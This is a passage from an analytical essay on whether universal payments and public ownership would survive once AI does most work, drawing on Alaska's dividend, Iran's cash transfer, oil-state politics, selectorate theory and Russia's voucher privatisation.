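In 2022, an election year, Alaskans received far more than in any other year on the list, partly because the payment included $662 of energy relief. Brooks notes that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. The Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025) shows that the basic dividend took 50% of the draw on the fund in the budget that paid for the 2022 cheque, against 24% the year before and 25% the year after. High oil prices also helped in 2022, so the election doesn't explain the whole jump. Still, the pattern resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which people get more in the years when they can threaten those in power.

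### Who gained from the cuts

The most obvious use of the money was public services. The fund pays for 50–60% of state operations in an ordinary year, Brooks reports, while oil revenue pays for about a third. In 2025 some members of the state House suggested a $1,000 dividend because the state couldn't afford both a larger one and a planned increase in school funding.

For 2026 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed paying the full formula amount, which would have raised spending on the dividend from $685 million to $2.37 billion. The Alaska Office of Management and Budget's *Fiscal Year 2027 Fiscal Summary* (2025) shows a deficit of $1.53 billion under that plan, with $2.96 billion left in the state's main savings account. Two such deficits would have emptied the account. The legislature instead set the dividend at $1,000, plus $200 of energy relief.

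The alternative to a smaller dividend was a tax, and the people who would have paid most of that tax also gained from the smaller dividend. Cutting dividends by $100 million takes about $160 from each of about 624,000 recipients. A family of four loses $640, which is about 2% of an income of $30,000 and 0.2% of an income of $300,000. Economists at the University of Alaska's Institute of Social and Economic Research (2026) compared this with other ways of closing the state's deficit and found that dividend cuts hit lower-income Alaskans hardest. In a 2017 analysis, the tax research group ITEP found that most Alaskan households would pay less under a graduated income tax.

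Visitors and seasonal workers also gained, because they would have paid part of a sales tax. ISER estimates that Alaskans would bear about 73% of a narrow sales tax. Keithley, drawing on the same study, estimates that they would bear 86% of a dividend cut, with nearly all the rest falling on the federal government through lower income tax receipts.

Keithley suspects legislators of self-dealing. *The appearance of self-dealing* counts 40 of Alaska's 60 legislators in the top fifth of incomes, the group that loses least when the dividend shrinks. This fits what Growiec and colleagues predict, that the wealthy will lobby against a growing basic income, but it shows only who benefited. Legislators also answer to voters who dislike taxes, and poorer Alaskans might have lost more from cuts to the schools and clinics they rely on than from smaller dividends. ISER estimates that each $100 million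 cut from state spending across the board eliminates 1,076 jobs, compared with 375 for the same cut to dividends and 291 for raising the same amount through a progressive income tax.

### Iran's monthly payment

Iran's payment was much larger relative to what people earned. In December 2010 the government of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which the state had subsidised heavily for decades. To compensate, it paid 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the time, for each member of nearly every household. More than 70 million people received the payment. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei put it at 29% of median household income.

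Iran's monthly payment stayed at 455,000 rials for more than eleven years. By 2021 consumer prices were roughly ten times as high as in 2010, so the payment bought about a tenth of what it had at first. It was worth less than $2 at the market exchange rate. The government made the deposits throughout and never had to announce a cut.

In May 2022, under President Ebrahim Raisi, the government replaced the old sum with larger ones when it ended a cheap exchange rate for importing staple foods. The poorest 30% of people were each to get 4 million rials a month, and the next 60% were to get 3 million. The richest 10% got nothing, so the scheme was no longer universal. The new amounts were also fixed in rials while prices were rising by around 40% a year.

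### Did people stop working?

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu used Alaska's dividend to test a common argument for keeping universal payments small, that recipients will work less. They compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted mix of other states whose employment had tracked Alaska's before 1982. After the dividend began, the share of people with a job was about the same in both, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher in Alaska, an increase of about 17%. One explanation they offer is that some people worked less, but Alaskans created jobs for others by spending their dividends locally.

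In Iran, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei used surveys that followed the same households over time to compare those for whom the new money mattered more with those for whom it mattered less. They found no evidence that the payments reduced hours or the number of people working, and women and self-employed men seem to have worked somewhat more. Iran is a harder test than Alaska of whether payments discourage work because its payment was much larger, but energy bills jumped at the same time, which makes the effect of the payments more difficult to isolate. Salehi-Isfahani has also linked a fall in poverty after 2010 to the payments, and part of the later rise in poverty to their shrinking value.

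Growiec and colleagues report broadly similar results from basic income trials elsewhere, with generally limited harm to work and better well-being. Whether payments discourage work will matter much less if AI does nearly all paid work, but until then opponents may well keep raising the question.

### Two ways to shrink a payment without abolishing it

Alaska's politicians shrank the dividend through yearly appropriation. The payment needs a new vote in each budget, so a bad year, a veto or a rival claim on the money can reduce it. Iran's payment was not indexed to prices or incomes, so its value fell whenever the government did nothing.

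A cut by appropriation is easier to resist than erosion by inflation, because somebody has to make the cut in public. Alaskans hear the amount of their dividend each September and can compare it with the formula. Iranians lost a little to inflation every month, so no single month was an obvious time to protest.

Since a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy even without much inflation, Growiec and colleagues consider tying it to national income or to capital. Under the national-income rule, the payments always make up a share u of everyone's total income after taxes and transfers. If N is what people have left after tax from work, capital and AI, then

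total income = N + u × total income, so total income = N/(1 − u).

Suppose people earn 100 in total, the state taxes all of it at 20%, and payments make up 20% of total income (u = 0.2). Earnings after tax (N) are then 80, total income is 80/0.8 = 100, and the payments come to 20. If earnings double, N is 160, total income is 200 and the payments rise to 40. In both cases, someone with an average income gets back exactly what they paid in tax.

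Growiec and colleagues argue that a payment funded by a tax on capital has to follow capital income to keep its effect in the long run. This link matters most while machines are replacing workers, because capital income then grows faster than the economy as a whole. Suppose the payments start at 20% of national income, and over the following years prices double, real national income doubles, and capital's share of income rises from 40% to 80%.

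| What the payment follows | What it buys afterwards | Its share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed sum) | Half as much | 5% |
| Prices | The same | 10% |
| National income | Twice as much | 20% |
| Capital income | Four times as much | 40% |

In the last row the state takes half of capital income both before and after, so the payment grows only because capital income does. Growiec and colleagues put *AI 2040*'s compute-pegged dividend in this category, since revenue from permits for chips and robots follows capital income. A payment tied to a tax on AI software would do badly in their model, because chips and robots become the scarce part and software's share of income eventually falls towards zero.

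Any rule in the last three rows would have prevented what happened in Iran, as long as the government followed it, but not what happened in Alaska. An index sets the size of the payment but does not guarantee that lawmakers will pay it. Alaska's formula was already an index, tied to the income of a growing fund, and lawmakers stopped following it after 2016.

A payment is protected from cuts by appropriation only if it rests on a rule that lawmakers can't change in an ordinary budget. Alaska has such a rule for its fund's principal but not for the dividend, and when money was short, the same politicians halved the dividend and left the principal alone. The judges said that only another constitutional amendment could take the dividend out of the yearly budget process. After 2016, such an amendment would also have forced the state to raise taxes, cut services or run down its savings. The constitution's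 framers disliked permanent earmarks for roughly this reason.

Even the principal isn't fully protected, because it keeps up with inflation only if legislators vote each year to move money into it from the earnings reserve, according to APFC's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The corporation's trustees want a constitutional amendment that would merge the two accounts into a single endowment. The merger would remove the risk that the reserve runs out and leaves nothing for the dividend or the state budget, but it wouldn't by itself settle how much goes to each.

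Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think it may be too fatalistic to expect states to stop supporting people whose work they no longer need, since every developed country already pays large sums to people who don't work, especially the elderly. That precedent offers some hope, but pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Alaska's dividend has even broader support in principle, since almost every voter receives it. It has survived for 44 years, yet in 2026 Alaskans got about a third of the amount set by the dividend's formula, even though they could still strike, vote and move to another state.

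## Oil states, and whether rulers neglect citizens they do not need

Alaska is part of the United States, where taxes on employment brought in just over 67% of government revenue in 2024, compared with 46% in Britain, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* Some oil states collect almost no tax on their citizens' pay. They are the closest existing examples of how rulers behave when they don't need their people's money, so they feature in the best-known argument that no dividend would last.

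### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting.
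2. AI that does nearly all work will bring in the money instead.
3. The same AI will make it easier to detect and defeat a revolt.
4. So governments and companies will lose their reasons to invest in people, and most will stop.

Many parents, for example, will always want human teachers for their children, but somebody has to pay those teachers, and better education will no longer raise the government's tax revenue.

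The argument fails without the third step. A government that can lose an election has to look after voters even if they bring in no money, so the argument holds only if AI weakens people politically as well as economically.

Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the one that afflicts oil states. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to prepare its people for other work, and oil states still need human soldiers and clerks. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will have arrived if rich countries' government accounts start to look like Saudi Arabia's. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

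Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone intends to neglect people. A firm replaces its staff with AI because its rivals are doing so. It spends some of the extra profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more staff. In the milder outcome, people keep getting richer, perhaps through a basic income, but lose their say over where the economy goes. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. If a country paid a generous dividend, its citizens could lose much of their influence before anyone felt poorer.

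*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. That assumption has held up well so far. It is harder to settle whether governments neglect people they don't need, and most of the evidence comes from oil states.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Economists call income from owning something scarce a rent. In 1970 Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, used "rentier state" for a state that receives large rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi later added that in such a state only a few people produce the rent and everyone else spends it. A rentier government can tax people lightly, so they have less reason to demand a say in its spending. It can also buy support with jobs and favours, and pay for a larger army and police force.

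In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested this idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether its dependence on fuel exports predicted its score five years later, controlling for income, earlier score, the size of the Muslim population and whether it was a rich Western country. Each extra percentage point of national income from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. That comes to roughly 1.5 points in Kuwait, Nigeria and Angola, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of national income.

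Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. The theory predicts this difference because the money from crops goes to many private growers. Taxes also seemed to matter, since countries that relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%.

But something else in a country's history might have made it both undemocratic and dependent on oil. To guard against this, researchers often compare each country only with itself over time, a method called country fixed effects. Ross reports in a footnote that oil's effect is no longer statistically significant under this method.

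In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to study 53 countries that relied heavily on oil or minerals. Only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen seemed to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also found no resource curse in fixed-effects tests on all countries.

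Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. Until 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' local assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil props up dictators by giving them money, two centuries of data would mostly cover years in which it could not have done so. The reply therefore compares the years before and after 1980:

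| Period | Yearly chance of becoming a democracy, without oil | Yearly chance, with oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Over the 22 years of the later period, a yearly chance of 3.70% compounds to about 56%, and one of 1.56% to about 29%. Countries that produced more than $500 worth of oil per person had a yearly chance of only 0.74%, or about 15% over the period.

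Andersen and Ross also show why looking only at oil states can mislead. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil became much more so. Their case is more convincing, although they admit they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. The effect is also modest, as they estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the curse may exist only in certain times and places, since the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and remained democracies.

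Recent studies that Andersen and Ross cite find that oil helps dictators stay in power but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic, which is fairly reassuring for democracies. But oil began to protect dictators when governments, rather than foreign companies, started to collect the profits. This is less reassuring for proposals to tax AI and pay everyone a dividend, because they need the government to collect the profits from AI.

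### Oil dictatorships that look after their people

These studies measure democracy, but dictators can still provide public services such as hospitals. Drago and Laine quote political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single ruler for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

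(Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, list Oman among the rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is hard to square with these figures.)

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most of the Gulf monarchies did. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat of revolt would protect citizens in an age of AI. A ruler who gives way under threat can return to repression afterwards, which is the commitment problem again, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove the threat.

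Kuwait shows how much a state can give people whose work it hardly needs. Its citizens make up less than a third of its nearly five million residents and pay no personal income tax. The state gives them free schooling and health care, cheap fuel and electricity, and interest-free housing loans. Most citizens with jobs work for the government, and the state tops up the pay of many who work for private firms.

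Kuwaitis' political rights have been repeatedly granted and withdrawn. Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family depended on merchants for money and had to listen to them. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to these merchants. Kuwait's 1962 constitution nevertheless created an elected parliament that could question ministers and vote them out. The emir closed it in 1976, reopened it in 1981 and closed it again in 1986. When Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled ruling family needed Kuwaitis' loyalty and promised to bring parliament back, and elections followed in 1992. In May 2024 a later emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The welfare state carried on, so its benefits do not seem to depend on parliament in the short term. But the government has since stripped tens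 of thousands of people of their nationality, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage, which puts their claim to citizens' benefits at risk.

Migrants do most of the private sector's work and receive almost none of these benefits. They can't vote, and very few become citizens. Under the sponsorship (*kafala*) system, their right to live in Kuwait depends on an employer, so a worker who complains or strikes risks deportation.

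Kuwait therefore only partly fits the intelligence curse. Migrants contribute more to the economy than citizens do, yet citizens are treated better. The economy needs migrants as a group, but an employer can replace any one of them, and the state can expel those who organise. The ruling family lives among citizens, recruits its officials from them and has needed their support in a crisis. Citizens seem to do well because they are politically important. But Kuwait doesn't show that they would remain important if machines staffed the ministries and the army.

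### What Norway had before oil

Norway gets a lot of money from oil and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. The usual explanation is that it was already democratic when companies found oil there. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that by then Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

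That makes sense given how easily each country's leader could have taken the money. A Norwegian prime minister who tried to keep the oil money would have faced judges, journalists and rival parties that predated the oil and didn't depend on it, while Equatorial Guinea's president faced nothing comparable.

But Norway was also richer than most countries that find oil, and Ross estimates that oil does less harm to democracy where people are already well off. In that study's model, a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. Early democracy doesn't always protect a country. Venezuela had decades of democracy, which oil revenues arguably helped to pay for, before its elected leaders dismantled it.

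Norway's government also never stopped needing its people, since about 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil and most adults work and pay tax. So Norway shows that a democracy can handle a windfall while its government still depends on its people for most of its income, but not what would happen if that dependence ended. The loss of that dependence is the part of the intelligence curse that matters most for life after transformative AI.

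### Whose support a ruler has to buy

The selectorate theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow is a more general account of why some rulers share and others don't. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in who rules, such as all voters or all members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs. In a two-party democracy it is about half the voters, and in a dictatorship it may be a few thousand officers and officials.

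Suppose a country has 5 million citizens and earns $10 billion a year from oil. If the ruler spends it all on roads, schools and hospitals, each citizen gets services worth $5,000. That is more than the $2,000 spent per citizen, because many people can use the same road. If the ruler instead gives the money in cash to a winning coalition of 2.5 million, each member gets $4,000, so services are the better way to buy support. With a coalition of 10,000, each member would get $1 million, and the ruler would choose cash. The ruler switches to cash when the coalition falls below 2 million, because each member's share is then more than $5,000.

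A small coalition also lets the ruler keep more. Suppose a ruling party has a million members, the ruler needs 10,000 of them, and a rival offers each of these supporters the full $1 million for changing sides. After the first year the rival will pick a new coalition from the whole party, so each defector has only a 1% chance of being in it. Let x be the yearly payment to each supporter, now and under the rival later on, and put a weight of 0.9 on next year. The supporter's choices are then worth

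stay loyal: x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x

change sides: 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 9x = 1,000,000 + 0.09x.

Supporters stay if each is paid at least about $101,000, so the ruler can retain all 10,000 of them for about $1 billion and keep the other $9 billion.

Voters who want public services are much harder to satisfy, because they can use the roads whoever is in power and so risk nothing by switching. If the government offers them services worth x dollars, staying is worth 10x and switching is worth 5,000 + 9x, so the government has to offer the full $5,000 or lose the election.

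In a dictatorship, AI that replaces officers and officials would shrink the coalition further. In a democracy, the coalition would stay at about half the voters, however few voters had jobs, as long as governments that lost elections had to leave office.

Formal models that predict rulers in oil states will neglect their people fit the Gulf poorly, since this didn't happen in Oman. Eibl and Hertog include work by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith among these models. The models fit better if a ruler also has to worry about people outside the ruling coalition who could revolt. Migrants in Kuwait are outside the coalition and can't safely revolt, which may be why they get so little.

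### Pensioners, disabled people and the taxes of the rich

The best reason to doubt that rulers will abandon people they don't need is that rich countries already support people who don't work, a precedent Trammell and Ho point to. The recipients include disabled and destitute people as well as pensioners. Many of them could not strike or fight, and disabled people are too few to decide most elections.

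Trammell and Ho also explain how rich taxpayers could keep such payments going without any threat from the poor. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others' taxes fund the inspectors and courts that make that person pay. The others keep paying because the same thing would happen to them if they cheated.

Suppose 1,000 people own all the robots and each owes $10 million a year in tax, which raises $10 billion for everyone else. Tax inspectors cost $100 million a year and catch four cheats out of five, who then have to pay $30 million each. Cheating saves $10 million but costs $24 million on average, so each owner pays. Even if half the owners cheated at once, the other half's taxes would cover the cost of the inspectors fifty times over. The tax can therefore be collected without strikes or generosity from the owners.

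History gives this argument some support. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that advanced economies built their welfare states to head off socialist revolutions, and concludes that elites will have no reason to back a basic income once AI has ended their dependence on workers. But rich countries kept pensions and public health care after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when few people there still feared a socialist revolution. Habit and shared beliefs about fairness can apparently keep a payment going after the original threat has gone, though rich countries still needed their workers in the 1990s.

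Rich taxpayers who police one another enforce whatever tax the law sets, however low. The same inspectors could enforce a tax of $1 million, which would pay for the police and courts and leave nothing for anyone else. Each of the 1,000 owners would then be $9 million a year better off. Trammell and Ho recognise that the wealthy could upset this sort of equilibrium by renegotiating it, so somebody other than the owners has to stop them from changing the law.

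Pensions and disability payments today depend on the support of voters, most of whom work or live with someone who does. Workers have reason to support these payments because they expect pensions of their own and know that an accident could leave them disabled. They also provide most of the money, though a tax on robots could fund a pension as well as a tax on wages does. Votes for the payments might even become easier to find, because once few people have jobs, nearly everybody will depend on the payments, forming a much larger bloc than pensioners ever have.

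Whether the transfers depend on working voters therefore comes down to whether votes still count when most voters don't work. A pensioner's vote counts as much as a nurse's because a government that ignored an election would face officials, soldiers and power-station staff who might refuse to cooperate. Pensioners have always voted alongside these workers, and no country has held elections in which nobody had work they could refuse to do, so the example of pensions is encouraging but inconclusive.

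### What Drago and Laine would do about it

Drago and Laine do not want to rely on redistribution alone, because they think institutions will weaken as people's work loses value. The Intelligence Curse makes three proposals, headed avert, diffuse and democratize.

Averting means preventing AI-related disasters by strengthening society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Drago and Laine want governments to fund this on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. They fear that a disaster would otherwise lead governments to put AI under central control, which they consider the most likely way to bring on the curse. For the same reason, they oppose a global regulator that could decide which AI systems companies may train.

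Diffusing means building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and spreading ownership of it. In the long run they imagine AI agents that each work for one person, earning money for their owner by using the owner's judgment and local knowledge. The state would tax the owner's income. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

Democratizing covers campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws and faster courts. It could also include a constitutional duty for governments to meet people's basic needs. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a sympathetic response, proposes going further by giving more power to citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot.

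The most obvious objection to the second proposal is that companies will stop paying for tools that need a person once cheaper tools can work without one. Drago and Laine concede that human augmentation is no "infinitely durable fix". They want to buy time for people to acquire a stake in the AI economy and for politics to catch up, and in 2025 they thought there were at least a few years left to do this. They noted that, on the trend at the time, it would be almost seven years before AI could do software tasks that take a person a month with 80% reliability. That trend came from the evaluation group METR, which has since found faster progress. Drago and Laine expected AI to need longer to master vague tasks that require a lot of context, but the time available still looks shorter than it did.

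Personal AI agents raise a similar problem. A company will pay Ann for her agent's work only if it can't run an equally good agent itself. Ann's local knowledge might protect her for a while. After that, she would need a law that reserves some of the work or the profit for people like her. Such a law would depend on the politics that the agents were supposed to make less important.

The democratic reforms are probably the most useful, given how much Norway's existing institutions seem to have helped. But the reforms would often constrain the same politicians who would have to pass them, and Drago and Laine don't explain why those politicians would agree. Acting soon might help a little, because politicians still need workers' votes and taxes.

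Irwin and colleagues also stress that governments should tax AI by usage while they still have a reason to care about citizens. If a company charged $1 for some use of an AI model, a 10% tax would add 10 cents. The revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit too.

This tax would raise money for a dividend, but it would also make governments less dependent on taxing people's work, which is how the resource curse begins. It would apply only to AI services sold to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. If AI companies came to sell mainly to other businesses, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, much of the economy would escape the tax.

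## Giving citizens shares: public wealth funds and Russia's vouchers

Drago and Laine hope that personal AI agents will give people a stake in the AI economy. Others would give people shares directly. Alaska's lawmakers could shrink the state's dividend just by voting for a smaller one. To cut people's income from shares, a government would have to take property from millions of owners or tax it more heavily, and both are harder to do quietly. Shares also gain value as the companies grow, so nobody has to keep raising the payment.

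Between 1992 and 1994, Russia offered every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. By the end of the decade, a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's oil and metals, and most people had gained little or nothing from their vouchers.

### Five schemes in order of control

Trammell and Ho rank schemes for sharing wealth after AGI by how much control they give people over the capital itself, as well as the income from it:

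1. **Philanthropy.** The owners of the robots give money away, and nobody else controls anything.
2. **Universal basic income.** Citizens receive cash. Their only control over companies comes from voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them.
3. **A sovereign wealth fund.** The state owns shares and passes on the returns. It can vote as a shareholder, and it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad.
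4. **Universal basic capital.** Citizens own the shares, cast the votes and collect the dividends themselves.
5. **Universal basic capital with kill switches.** Each citizen owns particular machines or buildings and has a device that can redirect, shut down or even destroy them.

Trammell and Ho admit that the order is a little rough. A state fund that uses its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than they would have as millions of small shareholders who never vote.

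A government could also pay people cash and let them buy shares. Trammell and Ho give reasons this might not be enough. People who are used to living on wages and trusting the state may save too little. Concentrated ownership could also harm people who had no part in it, because in a world of self-replicating drones the richest might turn their wealth into political power. And one large fund can invest and vote more cheaply than millions of small owners.

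The kill switch is meant to replace the strike. Suppose Ann's robots earn her $50,000 a year. If the government tries to seize them, she loses everything whether or not she destroys them, so her threat to destroy them is believable. But if the government takes only $10,000 a year, carrying out the threat would cost her the other $40,000, so the government can ignore the threat and take another $10,000 the next year.

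Switching the robots off for a month is a better threat, since it costs Ann only about $4,200. But one person's robots hardly matter to a government, so many owners would have to coordinate, as union members must. Anyone who hacked or bought up enough of the switches could also hold the economy to ransom. Trammell and Ho accept that a badly built system would be immensely risky, and they propose it mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

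### Three proposals to spread ownership

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth and pay them dividends. It could invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI. According to Futurism, governments and AI companies would work out together where the fund's first money would come from. The paper doesn't settle who would manage the fund, who would vote its shares or whether the fund could sell them.

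OpenAI's web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas in the accompanying paper as "early and exploratory". By 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing research grant recipients. In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed giving the American government 5% of the company, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. Paying out 5% of the stake's value each year would give each person about $6 a year.

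President Trump said in June that his administration would "look into" a government stake in AI firms, as Beecher Local reported in *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). In February 2025 he had ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but sixteen months later the government had not set one up.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is far more specific. Any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics would have to issue enough new shares to the Treasury to give the public half ownership. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. If the company later gave shares to its staff, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund. Companies that also do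 other business would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

A new seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund, vote its shares and put its representatives on company boards. The bill bars payouts that would force the fund to sell shares, but does not otherwise stop the commission from selling them.

Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year, or $350 billion, would give every American more than $1,000. If the fund doesn't sell shares, that money has to come mainly from dividends. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none because they spend their money on growth.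 The office also says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. But a fund that owns half of a company bears half of any fall in its value, even if it got the shares for free.

The bill also only authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund each year. Congress would still have to vote for the money and could spend it on health care or housing instead of cheques, the same weakness that hurt Alaska's dividend.

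Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. By mid-August it had one sponsor and had not moved beyond the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

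*AI 2040* would give everyone tradable shares in space. One attraction is that hardly anybody owns anything there yet, so no company has to give up half of itself. But the shares might pay nothing for decades, and people differ a lot in how long they can wait. Suppose a share will be worth $1 million in twenty years. To an investor who expects 5% a year on other investments, it is worth about $377,000 today. To somebody paying 30% interest on debts, it is worth about $5,300. If the investor offers $10,000, both will be glad to trade, and the investor will own the share when it is worth $1 million. In the scenario, the citizen's dividend would keep most people out of that kind of debt, as long as the government kept paying it.

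### How Russia handed out its companies

*Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) defends Russia's voucher programme and explains the thinking behind it, to which the three economists had contributed. They wanted to put state companies beyond the reach of politicians, who use them to win votes or prevent unrest, for example by making them hire too many people or build factories in the wrong places. They also wanted to act fast, because they thought any further delay would stop the reform altogether.

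From October 1992, 150 million Russians could collect a voucher at their local savings bank for 25 rubles, about five American cents. By the end of January 1993, people had collected nearly 97% of them. Each had a face value of 10,000 rubles, about a sixth of a month's factory pay by Boycko and colleagues' wage figures. People could sell their voucher for cash, swap it for shares in an investment fund or use it to bid for shares in a company.

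If a company offered 10,000 shares and people bid 5,000 vouchers, each voucher bought two shares. In the first seven months, the average was 1.8 shares per voucher.

Vouchers traded for less than $10 each through the first half of 1993. Boycko and colleagues calculated that people had used about 15 million of them to buy 3% of Russian industry. At $10 each, those vouchers were worth $150 million, which implies a value of about $5 billion for all of Russian industry, as much as one large American company. The truck maker ZIL, with 103,000 workers, was valued at $16 million, and a Moscow hotel with 154 workers at $8 million.

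American manufacturers were worth about $100,000 per worker at the time, and Russian ones about $100. The economists estimated that Russia's poverty could explain a tenfold gap but not a thousandfold one. They concluded that buyers expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99% of what should have gone to shareholders. The price of a voucher more than doubled, to over $20, after President Yeltsin dissolved a hostile parliament in the autumn of 1993, which suggests that much of the buyers' fear was political.

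### Why managers ended up in control

The public auctions came last. Before them, the managers and workers of each company chose one of three ways to buy shares in it themselves:

| Option | What managers and workers got | Companies choosing it by July 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quarter of the shares free, without votes, and a further 5% that top managers could buy cheaply | 21% |
| 2 | 51% of the shares, with votes, at a low fixed price | 78% |
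| 3 | Up to 40% for managers, at a very low price | 1% |

The price in the second option was 1.7 times the book value of the company's assets in July 1992. Consumer prices then rose about ninefold in 1993 alone, so the shares soon became a bargain. Only about 22% of a typical company's shares went to the public auctions.

Boycko and colleagues present this as necessary to get anything done. Managers and workers already ran the companies in practice, and their lobbies controlled parliament, where some members wanted workers to own everything. A programme that gave outsiders control would have failed.

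In two small surveys covering 55 companies in total, managers and workers together owned an average of 70% and 61% of their companies. Managers owned about 17% in the survey that counted them separately, but they controlled much more because workers voted with them, often under threat of dismissal. Managers also rigged shareholder votes, refused to record outsiders' share purchases and physically threatened people who challenged them.

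*Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes* (Fox and Heller, 2000) attributes the failures that followed to this gift of shares to insiders and to company boundaries that made no business sense. Soviet enterprises were not designed to compete in a market, and privatisation turned many of them into companies without reorganising them.

### Funds that pooled vouchers, in Russia and the Czech Republic

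Investment funds were supposed to give small owners some influence over companies. By mid-1993, about 550 Russian funds had collected 25 million vouchers, a sixth of the total, from 12 million people. But they had invested only about a third of the vouchers in companies, and many were trading vouchers for profit. Some funds disappeared with the vouchers they had collected.

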